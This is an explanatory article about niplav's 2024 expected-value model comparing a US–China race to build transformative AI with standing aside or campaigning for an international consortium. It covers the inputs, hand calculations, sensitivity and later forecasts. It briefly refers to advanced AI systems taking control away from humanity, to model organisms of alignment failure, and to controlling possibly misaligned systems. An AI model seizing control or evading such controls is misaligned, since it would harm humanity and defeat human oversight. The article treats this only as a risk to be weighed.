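# niplav's 2024 model of an AI race between the United States and China

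## What the model compares and how it measures outcomes

On 2 July 2024 the pseudonymous writer niplav published *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of AI, and on the EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good. The post estimates how good the long-run future would be if the United States raced China to build very powerful AI, and if it did not.

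Racing scores slightly higher on average than standing aside, about 0.75 against 0.72 on a scale where human extinction is 0. Campaigning for a single international project scores higher than racing if the campaign has at least a 20% chance of success. Racing still scores higher at 10%, the only other chance niplav tried, so the break-even point is somewhere between 10% and 20%.

### The dispute

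niplav wrote the post as a dialogue between two invented characters. Abdullah wants to pause the development of transformative AI, because he thinks it plausible that advanced AI systems would take control away from humanity. Benjamin answers that a pause would hold back only the United States and its allies, and that China would then get there first. Abdullah replies that it makes no difference who is first while nobody knows how to align such a system, that is, how to make it pursue the aims its builders intend. Benjamin accuses him of changing his position: a moment ago disaster was plausible, and now Abdullah talks as if it were certain.

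Benjamin has a point, because if disaster is unlikely, it may matter a great deal which government wins. If disaster is certain whoever builds the technology, his worry about China is irrelevant. Between those extremes, the answer depends on how likely disaster is in each case and how much worse a Chinese-led future would be than an American-led one, and neither man has specified either. In the conversation that niplav would like to hear, Abdullah admits that he was imprecise and proposes to calculate, quoting Leibniz's motto "Calculemus" ("let us calculate"). Most of the text that follows in niplav's piece is Abdullah's calculation, with the code alongside.

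American politicians and executives had much the same argument in September 2026. President Trump, when asked whether he would support slowing AI development, cited China as his reason not to, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, but only as much as it could without letting China catch up. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, held a discussion that month titled *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

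niplav did not claim to settle how good or bad Chinese leadership in AI would be. The stated goal was to make people think about the subject in quantities, and niplav asks readers to "criticize and calculate". The result came as a surprise. In the comments under the post niplav wrote of having expected the model to favour not racing, and in the dialogue it is Abdullah, the advocate of a pause, who has to change his mind. An author who expected the opposite answer probably did not choose the inputs to produce this one. That speaks for niplav's good faith, though it is no evidence that the inputs are right.

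### The terms

In the model, the United States and China race to build transformative AI (TAI). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined TAI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added that an AI system would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it could do the work of most full-time jobs that existed in 2016 at roughly the cost of employing people. Surveillance or weapons technology built on AI could also qualify if it drove the transition itself.

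TAI is defined by its effects, whether or not it resembles a human mind, so the term is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. A system that sped up science enormously but failed at much else could be transformative without being general. In niplav's model, TAI arrives at a single moment, and the outcome depends on who builds it and under what conditions.

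niplav uses p(doom) to mean the probability that TAI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's future potential, either through extinction or through a permanent loss that leaves people alive. The model uses several p(doom) values because each is the chance of catastrophe given that a particular builder gets to TAI first, either with or without a race. The p(doom) figures other people quote often differ in which outcomes they count as doom, what period they cover, and whether they assume that somebody builds very powerful AI. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a mean probability of 14.4% and a median of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a century.

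niplav compares options with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by probability. Suppose one policy carries a 25% risk of extinction, worth 0, and otherwise leads to a future worth 0.8. Its expected value is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If a second policy carries a 10% risk of extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 0.6, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The first policy is better on this measure, even though its risk of extinction is more than twice as high. The model trades off the chance of surviving TAI against the quality of what comes afterwards in this way throughout.

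In the example, each input is a single number. niplav was unsure of the inputs and gave each one a range of values, some more likely than others. A computer draws one value at random from each range, calculates the result, and repeats the process at least 100,000 times. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, which niplav ran with the Python package squigglepy. Like the sum above, it gives an average, but it also shows how widely the results vary and how often a policy ends in a future worse than extinction. The ranges are niplav's guesses, and more draws cannot correct a badly chosen one.

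### The three options

The model has two players, the United States and the People's Republic of China (PRC). niplav leaves out all other countries to keep the analysis simple, and says there are few serious contenders anyway.

In the race world, both countries build TAI as soon as they can, and either may win. The simulation draws an arrival date for each country. The country with the earlier date wins, and the simulation then applies that country's p(doom) and value.

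In the no-race world, the United States stands aside and the PRC is certain to build TAI, some years later than it would have in a race. niplav assumes that a PRC without a rival would be less reckless, put more effort into alignment, and have more time for moral reflection and for consulting its population. The risk is therefore somewhat lower, and the outcome somewhat more valuable, than if the PRC had won a race.

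Under the third option, the United States stays out of the race and tries to persuade its allies and the PRC to join one international project. niplav suggests that it might do so by demonstrating "model organisms" of alignment failures, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show a particular fault. If persuasion works, the joint project builds TAI, which is the best outcome in the model. If it fails, the United States still stays out and the PRC builds TAI alone, as in the no-race world. The value of this option therefore depends heavily on the probability that persuasion works.

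### The MAGIC proposal

The joint project is modelled on a published proposal for an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) defines advanced AI by the amount of computation used to train it, and suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer). Member states would outlaw larger training runs outside the consortium, require cloud-computing companies to block them, and verify one another's enforcement. To make the ban last, they would also monitor the supply of specialised AI chips, and withhold these chips and the equipment for making them from countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

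The consortium's researchers would begin with systems about as capable as those of 2023, try to make them provably safe, and only then move slowly to stronger ones. Without a proof of safety, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. This is why niplav describes the MAGIC case as free of time pressure, and why the model has MAGIC reach TAI about 20 years later than a racing United States would. The site would be among the most secure on Earth, isolated from the internet and in a neutral country such as Singapore. Members would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues see as a main reason for states to join, especially those that would otherwise have no part in the race.

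They concede that putting all the research in one institution could slow it down and that wide membership would make secrecy harder. They also concede that if programmers learn to train powerful models with less computation, a limit on computation would catch fewer of them, and the consortium would have to keep lowering it. MAGIC would not restrict narrow AI systems below the limit, but a narrow system could be transformative under Karnofsky's definition, a difference niplav doesn't address. The model assumes that a working consortium would build TAI first, but this is therefore not quite guaranteed.

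For niplav's purposes, the largest gap in the proposal is political, because Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside whether governments would agree to a moratorium. They imagine that the United States and a small group of other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, might pass national bans first and build a treaty on them later. Niplav's second result depends on the chance that the PRC joins, which Hausenloy and colleagues do not estimate. In the dialogue, Benjamin says that 10% "doesn't sound crazy" but that he cannot believe 20%, and the conversation ends without settling the choice between racing and advocacy.

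Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed the consortium again in *Taking control*, together with a global cap on computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites their proposal. Governments are still far from creating such a consortium. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and that China's short record of the meeting gives little further detail. Agreeing on guardrails is a much smaller commitment than handing all advanced development to a shared laboratory.

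### The scale

niplav needs a common unit for outcomes as different as extinction and a century of Chinese or American leadership, and fixes two points. Extinction has the value 0. A future in which MAGIC has built TAI and no catastrophe has followed has an average value of 1. All other futures take their scores relative to these two.

A score of 1 is a reference point, not a maximum. niplav says that a MAGIC-led future need not be the best possible one, or even an acceptable one. The simulation produces some futures that score above 1 and some that score below 0, which are worse than extinction. The scale does assume that a MAGIC-led future is better than extinction, but niplav is "anxiously uncertain" even of that. If the assumption were wrong for all MAGIC-led futures, every score would change sign and the ranking of the options would reverse.

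Anyone who accepts a score of 0.8 for a future should be indifferent between having that future for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of a MAGIC-led future and a 20% chance of extinction. The gap of about 0.03 between racing and standing aside is therefore equivalent to roughly three percentage points of extinction risk, when the alternative to extinction is a MAGIC-led future.

The calculation gives the value 0 to everything that p(doom) covers, so a permanently stunted future with living people in it counts the same as extinction. It also gives no value to time. People in the no-race world would have a few more years before TAI changed or ended their lives, and niplav calculates how many but leaves them out of the score. The value of this delay depends on whether life is better before or after TAI. niplav expects life after TAI to be far better, but notes that the Neolithic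 revolution, the change from foraging to farming, was arguably bad for the people who lived through it.

### The no-race option as described and as calculated

Near the start of the post, niplav lists the quantities the model needs and describes what the United States does if it doesn't race. It tries to convince other countries, including the PRC, not to build TAI, possibly by force. It also continues alignment research and shares the results that help with safety. The calculation doesn't include any of these activities.

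The quantities niplav lists under that description don't match it. They are the time until the PRC builds TAI, the probability of extinction, and the value of worlds in which the PRC builds aligned TAI, all of which assume that persuasion has failed. The list includes no probability that the PRC agrees, no value for a world in which nobody builds TAI, and no allowance for the dangers of using force. It also leaves out the shared research. niplav does give the PRC a lower p(doom) without a race than with one, but the reason given is that the PRC would be less hurried, not that it would have American help.

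Abdullah partly acknowledges this later, when he observes that the calculation so far has assumed "the US just sits back and does nothing while the PRC develops TAI". He addresses it with the third option, which reintroduces persuasion, but only persuasion to join MAGIC. The model still leaves out coercion and any agreement that nobody should build TAI. The first of the two headline results is therefore narrower than the title of the post suggests. It compares racing with an unconditional American withdrawal that leaves TAI to the PRC. Many people who argue against a race have other policies in mind, and niplav's model doesn't estimate outcomes for most of them.

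## The inputs and the calculation, step by step

For each possible builder of TAI, niplav's model uses a p(doom), a value if humanity survives, and a range of arrival dates. The table below lists all of these inputs.

The post uses normal distributions (bell curves) for dates and values. The table lists each one's mean, then its standard deviation, which measures its width. The post uses beta distributions for p(doom) because they stay between 0 and 1, as a probability must. A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). The distribution for p(doom) if the United States wins a race has a = 2 and b = 18, so its mean is 2/20, or 10%.

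| Input | Distribution | Mean | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of TAI, US in a race | 70% normal (2035, 5), 30% normal (2060, 20) | 2042.5 | Approximates an updated forecast by Ajeya Cotra with a median of 2037 |
| Arrival, PRC in a race | 70% normal (2036, 5), 30% normal (2061, 20) | 2043.5 | The PRC is about one year behind |
| Arrival, PRC without a race | 70% normal (2040, 5), 30% normal (2065, 20) | about 2047.5 | Without a rival the PRC takes four years longer |
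| Arrival, MAGIC | 70% normal (2055, 5), 30% normal (2080, 20) | about 2062.5 | About 20 years slower than the US in a race |
| p(doom), US wins race | beta (2, 18) | 10% | None |
| p(doom), PRC wins race | beta (1.5, 6) | 20% | Alignment gets less attention in China |
| p(doom), PRC without a race | beta (1.06, 6) | 15% | Less recklessness, more alignment work |
| p(doom), MAGIC | beta (2, 96) | 2% | Building TAI is risky even without time pressure |
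| Value, US wins race | normal (0.95, 0.25) | 0.95 | Somewhat worse than MAGIC |
| Value, PRC wins race | normal (0.80, 0.50) | 0.80 | Several, set out below |
| Value, PRC without a race | normal (0.85, 0.45) | 0.85 | More time for moral reflection and for undoing power grabs |
| Value, MAGIC | normal (1, 0.1) | 1 | Fixed as the reference point |
| Value, extinction | none | 0 | Fixed as the reference point |

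### The arrival dates

Cotra published her original forecast, Bio Anchors, in 2020. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, she made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, some based on the human brain, and averaged them. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing and calculated when there would be enough. Her median for the first year somebody could afford to train TAI was 2052.

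niplav cites a later update by Cotra with a median of 2037. The figure probably comes from a written debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, in *AI Timelines*, where Cotra gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40. Cotra's two medians refer to different events, so the move from 2052 to 2037 is not purely a change of mind. niplav used her number as a "move of defensive epistemics", a figure that readers would find hard to dismiss, and personally expected TAI about five years sooner.

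The simulation approximates the forecast by drawing the American date from one of two bell curves. It uses a narrow curve centred on 2035 in 70% of draws and a wide one centred on 2060 in the other 30%. The median is about 2037, as intended, and the long tail of late dates raises the mean to 2042.5.

These dates now look late. Astral Codex Ten says a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, mainly because Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Cotra has also found her more recent forecasts too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raised that to more than 100 hours, after a model released in February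 had already reached about 12 hours.

The calendar year itself does not affect niplav's result. The dates affect the score only by determining who wins the race, and moving both countries' dates forward by ten years would leave the winner of every draw unchanged. The no-race and MAGIC dates have no effect on the scores.

The American chance of winning can be worked out by hand. Each country's date comes from either its near curve (around 2035) or its far curve (around 2060), which makes four cases:

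| US date from | PRC date from | Share of draws | US is first in |
|---|---|---|---|
| near curve | near curve | 49% | 55.6% |
| near curve | far curve | 21% | 89.6% |
| far curve | near curve | 21% | 12.2% |
| far curve | far curve | 9% | 51.4% |

Weighted by their shares, these give the United States 53.3% of the wins. This is close to even, despite its one-year lead, because the simulation draws the two countries' dates independently. Most of the uncertainty about TAI concerns how hard it is to build, which should be the same for both countries. But in 42% of draws, one country gets a date from the near curve and the other from the far one, as if TAI were easy to build in one country and hard in the other. niplav acknowledges this flaw in the post, but found no easy way to fix it and thought it might affect the outcome slightly. It lowers the score for racing because it makes the American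 lead count for less.

About 2% of the American dates fall before 2024, the year of the post, because niplav didn't cut off the early end of the race curves.

### The risk of catastrophe

niplav gives no argument for the 10% for an American win. A footnote puts niplav's own p(doom) at about 55%, but niplav explained in the comments that the model uses lower values to take the median reader's perspective, so the result doesn't rest on niplav's own estimate of the danger.

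niplav sets the PRC's risk at twice the American one because the alignment problem seems to get less attention there, and because discussion of AI in many East Asian countries seems to centre on whether machines are conscious, which is a distraction from the question of catastrophe. Three considerations keep the figure from going above 20%.

1. Success at alignment may depend mostly on whether the problem turns out to be easy, and less on how hard people try.
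2. The PRC's government may be better able to act on a warning. If Xi Jinping came to believe that AGI threatened humanity's existence, that view could spread through the state and lead to strict controls, such as nationalising AGI projects or auditing them. In the United States the issue would immediately become partisan. niplav endorses this argument strongly, and a related one, that China handled Covid better than the West did, only weakly.
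3. Chinese education favours science and engineering over law and the humanities, and Xi himself studied chemical engineering. Leaders have to be able to tell a real technical solution from a false one, and it is hard to delegate that judgement.

The first consideration seems hard to reconcile with the other inputs. If effort makes little difference to alignment, it is hard to see why an unhurried consortium would have a risk of only 2%.

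niplav professes to know less about Chinese engineers and officials than about American ones, and so gives the PRC a wider curve. Its standard deviation is about 14 percentage points, against 6.5 for the United States. Without a race, the PRC's mean risk falls by five points to 15%.

### The value of a future led by the PRC

niplav assigns a value of 0.80 to a future in which the PRC wins a race and humanity survives, only 0.15 below the value of an American victory. This is the input most likely to surprise an American reader.

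The scale is part of the explanation. niplav is about 75% confident that extinction would be really bad, and compared with extinction, most futures with people in them look similar. niplav also thinks most of the future's value lies in settling the reachable universe after a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Almost every government would probably do poorly by that standard, so an American government has less of an advantage than it might seem. It also might not remain democratic. niplav puts a 35% chance on the people in charge of American TAI no longer listening to the population and taking all power for themselves.

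Another argument is that who holds power during a transition may not matter in the long run. niplav quotes someone asking whether a visitor to Europe today would notice if Carthage had won the Punic Wars against Rome. The argument fails if a good future requires unusual philosophical ability and liberal societies have more of it, but niplav would be "pretty surprised" if so. The argument also depends on the effects of a victory with TAI fading as those of ancient victories did, which would not happen if a state used TAI to make its rule permanent.

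The remaining arguments are about China as it is. To niplav, Xi seems less uncaring and malevolent than history's worst dictators. The average citizen's daily life also seems tolerable, since most people work, spend time with their families and go shopping. Despite the censorship and discrimination, niplav would not give up 10% of a lifespan to avoid living that way. China's growth since 1975 is also probably the most impressive escape from poverty in history.

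niplav also writes that the PRC "hasn't started any wars" or begun killing large parts of its population, and names the genocide of the Uyghurs as "the glaring exception", adding that quantifying how bad it is would be "a separate exercise". The 0.80 therefore includes no explicit deduction for it. The claim about wars is wrong as it stands, since Chinese troops invaded Vietnam in 1979, and niplav mentions the conquest of Tibet a few lines later as a reason for unease. How far the PRC would try to control the rest of the world is the question on which niplav feels least informed, and for the value of a future shaped by TAI it may be the most important one. The standard deviation of 0.5, twice the American one, reflects some of this doubt. Other writers have taken up the question separately, for instance in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* on the EA Forum.

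### Working out the averages by hand

With these means, a reader can reproduce the headline figures on a pocket calculator. An American win is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and a Chinese win is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Weighting them by each country's chance of winning gives the value of racing:

0.5327 × 0.855 + 0.4673 × 0.64 ≈ 0.7545

If the United States stands aside, the score is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.722. Standing aside improves the score of a Chinese-led outcome from 0.64 to about 0.72, but gives up a better-than-even chance of scoring 0.855. In this model, the improvement is slightly too small to make up for the loss.

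A successful campaign for MAGIC scores 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, and a failed one scores 0.722, the same as not racing. With a 10% chance of success, advocacy scores 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.722 ≈ 0.748, just below the score for racing. With a 20% chance, it scores 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.722 ≈ 0.774.

| Option | Mean by hand | Mean reported | Median reported | Variance reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.7545 | 0.7544 | 0.777 | 0.123 |
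| Standing aside | 0.7224 | 0.7217 | 0.708 | 0.161 |
| Advocacy, 10% chance | 0.7481 | 0.7478 | 0.763 | none (0.152 by hand) |
| Advocacy, 20% chance | 0.7738 | 0.7740 | 0.823 | 0.141 |

The two columns of means differ by less than 0.001, about what random variation would produce with 100,000 draws or more. The short method works because the simulation draws each p(doom) and each value independently, and when two quantities are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. The simulation was therefore unnecessary for ranking by expected value and only adds information about how widely the results spread.

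The assumption that survival and value are independent is doubtful, because a government careful enough to avoid catastrophe might also be more likely to use TAI well. If the two had a correlation of 0.5 for every builder, racing would still score higher, at about 0.775 compared with 0.751 for standing aside, but the gap would shrink from 0.032 to 0.024.

The post contains some slips, but none affects the reported scores, which agree with the inputs. niplav prints the race world's mean, 0.7544, under the name of the non-race variable, which confuses the comparison for a reader who trusts the label. The hand calculation shows that the figure belongs to racing, and the post later prints nearly the same number under the right name. Several variables also change names between their definition and their use, so the code gives an error if copied as printed. For example, the value of an American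 win is first "us_race_val" and then "val_us_race_val". niplav also gives the mean American arrival date as about 2044, a year after the Chinese one, and wonders why. The correct mean is 2042.5, a year before the Chinese one.

### The spread of the results

The median score for racing is 0.07 higher than for standing aside, more than twice the difference between their means. Most American victories score close to 0.86, while scores for Chinese victories vary widely, and the low ones pull down racing's mean more than its median. Raising advocacy's chance of success from 10% to 20% increases its median score by 0.06, because the MAGIC draws cluster near 0.98, above the median of the other draws.

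The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is higher without a race. Taking square roots gives standard deviations of about 0.35 for racing and 0.40 for standing aside. The difference arises because niplav is less sure about the value of a Chinese-led future than about the value of an American-led one, and in the model, standing aside leads to a Chinese-led future unless there is a catastrophe.

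Both variances are too low to reflect how much actual outcomes could vary. In each draw, the simulation multiplies the value of the future by the chance of survival instead of simulating whether the catastrophe happens. A draw with a 20% risk and a future worth 0.8 counts as 0.64, although the real outcome would be either 0 or 0.8. Using a further random draw to determine whether each catastrophe happens would leave the means unchanged but raise the variances to about 0.226 for racing and 0.264 for standing aside.

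niplav adds that neither option stochastically dominates the other. One option dominates another in this sense if, whatever score one picks as a threshold, it has at least as good a chance of exceeding it, and for some threshold a better one. Everyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones would then choose it, however they feel about risk. By hand, racing has the better chance of exceeding 0.5, about 79% against 71%. It is also slightly less likely to end below 0, in 2.6% of draws against 2.9%. At the top the order reverses. Standing aside exceeds 1 in 23.9% of draws and racing in 23.1%, and for scores above 1.5 the figures are about 3% and 1.4%.

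So somebody who cared mainly about reaching the very best futures could coherently prefer standing aside. But that would be a weak reason, because niplav doesn't explain how a Chinese-led future might turn out much better than one led by MAGIC. The high scores come from using a wide bell curve, which extends as far up as down.

### Normal or lognormal values

In the dialogue, Benjamin finds these bell curves (normal distributions) "questionable at best" for the value of the future and thinks lognormals would be far better. A lognormal distribution is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It never goes below zero and has a long tail of very high values, so it would suit someone who believes that a few possible futures are many times better than the typical one. niplav had considered that the value of the future could have extreme tails if the coming century has an unusually large influence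 on everything after it, but it was unclear whether they would be on the good side or the bad, and niplav chose the normal distribution for want of a better idea.

If the new curves had the same means as the old ones, the ranking by expected value would not change, because the hand calculation uses only the means. The medians and variances would change, and futures worse than extinction would disappear, because a lognormal curve excludes them by construction. Whether they should be excluded is a separate question.

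A modeller who switched to lognormals might well keep the medians the same instead, which would change the means. A lognormal's mean is higher than its median, and the gap grows with the width of the curve, so the means rise more for the PRC, whose values are more uncertain. Suppose the medians are 0.95 for an American win, 0.80 for a Chinese win in a race and 0.85 for the PRC without a race, and each curve's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale equals the ratio of standard deviation to mean in niplav's original. The means are then about 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98. Racing and standing aside nearly tie, at 0.835 and 0.831. Benjamin's objection therefore has some merit, but only if the change of curve also raises the average value of a Chinese-led future.

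## How far the result depends on the numbers chosen

Racing beats standing aside by only about 0.03, so modest changes to the inputs can reverse the order. The ranking depends only on the means, which makes it easy to find the break-even value of any one input: keep the others fixed and solve an equation. If p is the chance of catastrophe after an American victory, for example, the two options are equal when

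0.5327 × 0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.4673 × 0.64 = 0.7224

and p is then about 16%. The table gives the break-even values of all seven inputs, calculated by hand in the same way.

| Input | niplav's mean | Racing loses its lead if the input is |
|---|---|---|
| p(doom), US wins race | 10% | above 16.4% |
| p(doom), PRC wins race | 20% | above 28.6% |
| p(doom), PRC without a race | 15% | below 11.2% |
| Value, US wins race | 0.95 | below 0.88 |
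| Value, PRC wins race | 0.80 | below 0.71 |
| Value, PRC without a race | 0.85 | above 0.89 |
| US share of race wins | 53.3% | below 38.3% |

niplav gave curves to the first six inputs, and in each case the break-even value is within one standard deviation of the mean. The value of a PRC-led future without a race has the least room. Raising it by 0.04, less than a tenth of its standard deviation, is enough to cancel racing's lead, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that value so precisely.

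### How much a race adds to the danger

In the race world, p(doom) is 0.533 × 10% + 0.467 × 20% = 14.7%, compared with 15% in the no-race world. So a race is very slightly safer than no race in niplav's model. Although niplav assumes that racing makes the PRC more reckless, the chance that the more careful United States wins outweighs this.

Since the risks are nearly equal, almost all of racing's advantage comes from the futures in which humanity survives. These are worth 0.884 on average after a race and 0.85 without one. That difference accounts for about 0.029 of racing's 0.032 advantage, and the difference in risk accounts for the other 0.003. Someone who did not care which government led the future would value the two options almost equally.

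One commenter on LessWrong told niplav, "You assume the conclusion". The commenter quoted niplav's remark that success at alignment is "not very elastic to human effort", and argued that races are bad precisely because they favour contestants who put less effort into alignment, so a race can do little harm if effort hardly matters. niplav replied that effort does matter in the model. Without a race the PRC's risk falls by five percentage points, and MAGIC's risk is lower than that of a racing United States by "more than two shannon" (a shannon is a unit of information, and here each one means halving the odds). niplav conceded that giving the point about elasticity such prominence may have been a mistake, and thought that effort could matter more than the model allows, but was sceptical.

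niplav assumes that the PRC would reduce its risk by half a shannon if it had no rival, from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of about 1 to 5.7. For not racing to break even with racing, the reduction would have to be one shannon, to odds of about 1 to 8. The inputs could therefore have produced either answer, so the commenter's charge is too strong. But the answer depends on the assumption that having no rival would cut the odds of catastrophe by less than half, which niplav defends only by intuition.

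Another commenter had built a similar model a few weeks earlier, found that racing was bad, and "had to really contort the parameter values" to get the opposite result. The commenter thought racing so harmful to safety that a PRC without a rival would be less likely to cause a catastrophe than a United States that had just won a race, but called this debatable. If p(doom) after an American win stays at 10%, p(doom) without a race must then be below 10%, and standing aside would score at least 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, more than racing.

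niplav's answer was that racing is indeed "pretty bad for safety". It also gave a personal p(doom) of about 60%, mostly from race scenarios, and about 45% without a race. The second figure is still high because niplav expects the more obvious safety measures, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable and controlling systems that might be misaligned, to remove only some of the risk. In the cases that remain, the problem is truly hard and the obvious measures don't help.

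With these figures, standing aside scores 0.55 × 0.85 ≈ 0.47, well above racing. Racing scores about 0.35 if the risk is 60% whoever wins, or about 0.37 if the PRC's risk is twice the American one, as in the post. Using the median reader's figures is reasonable in a piece meant to persuade people who disagree about the danger, but the headline result is therefore not what niplav's own beliefs imply.

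Racing stays ahead in the model if all three p(doom) values are multiplied by the same number, whether that number is 0 or 4. With risks of 40%, 80% and 60%, for example, it wins by about 0.38 to 0.34, so the model doesn't imply that pessimists should stand aside and optimists should race. niplav's personal figures reverse the result because with them the race adds 15 percentage points to the total risk, whereas with the post's figures it adds nothing. People who disagree about racing therefore have to argue about how much of the danger comes from racing itself. The p(doom) that people usually quote is for AI in general and doesn't settle this.

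The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 against the view that powerful countries should, out of self-interest, hurry to build AGI before their competitors. They think racing would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear war more likely and partly by making technical safety research less effective. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they regard cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, as a safer way to get most of the benefits.

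Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claims about risk apply to niplav's model, even though they consider each country's own interest and niplav considers the value of the future for everyone. If a race damages safety research enough to add 3.7 percentage points to p(doom) for both countries, racing is no longer the better option. The model leaves out the danger of nuclear war, but a 4.3% chance that racing leads to a war as bad as extinction before anyone builds TAI would have the same effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would dominate, which weakens the case for racing because it makes who wins matter less. A reader who finds their argument about risk only moderately convincing has enough reason to reject niplav's first result.

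### The threshold for advocacy

The chance of success at which campaigning for MAGIC matches racing lies between the 10% and 20% that niplav tried. The exact threshold q is where

q × 0.98 + (1 − q) × 0.722 = 0.7545

which gives about 12.5%, or one chance in eight. That is much closer to the 10% that Benjamin accepts in the dialogue than to the 20% he rejects. With niplav's personal p(doom) figures there is no threshold, because a failed campaign leads to the no-race world, which already scores higher than racing.

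### The American lead

Linking the two countries' arrival dates, by contrast, makes racing look much better. niplav drew the dates independently. A commenter proposed drawing a date for the United States and putting China's one year later, give or take a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one year. The commenter called this "still inaccurate but better".

With linked dates, the United States wins about 84% of races instead of 53%. Racing then scores 0.84 × 0.855 + 0.16 × 0.64 ≈ 0.82, and its lead over standing aside triples to about 0.10. Advocacy would need a 38% chance of success to match racing. niplav asked whether linking the dates would reduce the variance, and it would, from 0.123 to about 0.080.

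niplav agreed that this was a much better way to model the race and later reported having made the PRC's dates depend on the American ones, adding that the values "didn't change perceptibly". That is hard to square with the calculation, since a rise from 0.75 to 0.82 would be more than twice the gap that gave the post its title. niplav's comment doesn't explain the difference. A much larger error in the PRC's date could account for it: with a standard deviation of five years, racing's score would rise by only 0.01. But then a one-year lead would mean very little, which was the fault the commenter wanted to correct.

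The size of the lead has a large effect on the result once the dates are linked. In the table, the standard deviation stays at one year and niplav's other inputs are unchanged.

| American lead | US share of wins | Score for racing | Chance of success advocacy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.75 | 10% |
| 3 months | 60% | 0.77 | 18% |
| 9 months | 77% | 0.81 | 33% |
| 1 year | 84% | 0.82 | 38% |
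| 2 years | 98% | 0.85 | 50% |

In the model, racing scores higher than standing aside even if the United States has no lead, and this holds until the PRC is almost four months ahead. Shorter timelines and a wider gap would not reverse this result if the other inputs stayed the same, because every additional American win raises the score for racing. niplav suggested in another reply that these changes might reverse it.

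Recent estimates of the lead vary with what people measure. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, citing export controls, China's still-developing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the smallest on record. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The 3% and 44-point gaps can both be real because they come from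 different tests, but neither can be converted directly into months, the unit niplav's model uses.

Comparing computing power gives the United States a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which amounts to a lead of one to two years. A commenter on niplav's post argued in 2024 that the PRC's shortage of hardware would delay it by additional years unless TAI needed little more computation than the systems of the time.

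niplav's one year is still a defensible figure, then, and if anything a little high for the models themselves. But a lead is only useful if the other side can't copy the work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that if an American company trains an AI able to replace its human researchers in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the finished model. This is in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Theft on that scale would move the race towards the top rows of the table.

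### When TAI arrives

Forecasts of the arrival date have changed much more since 2024 than estimates of the lead. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which would probably count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition. niplav's curve for the United States puts only about 7% of arrival dates before 2028.

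Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own models had given less than a 4% chance that AI would contribute this much by November 2026.

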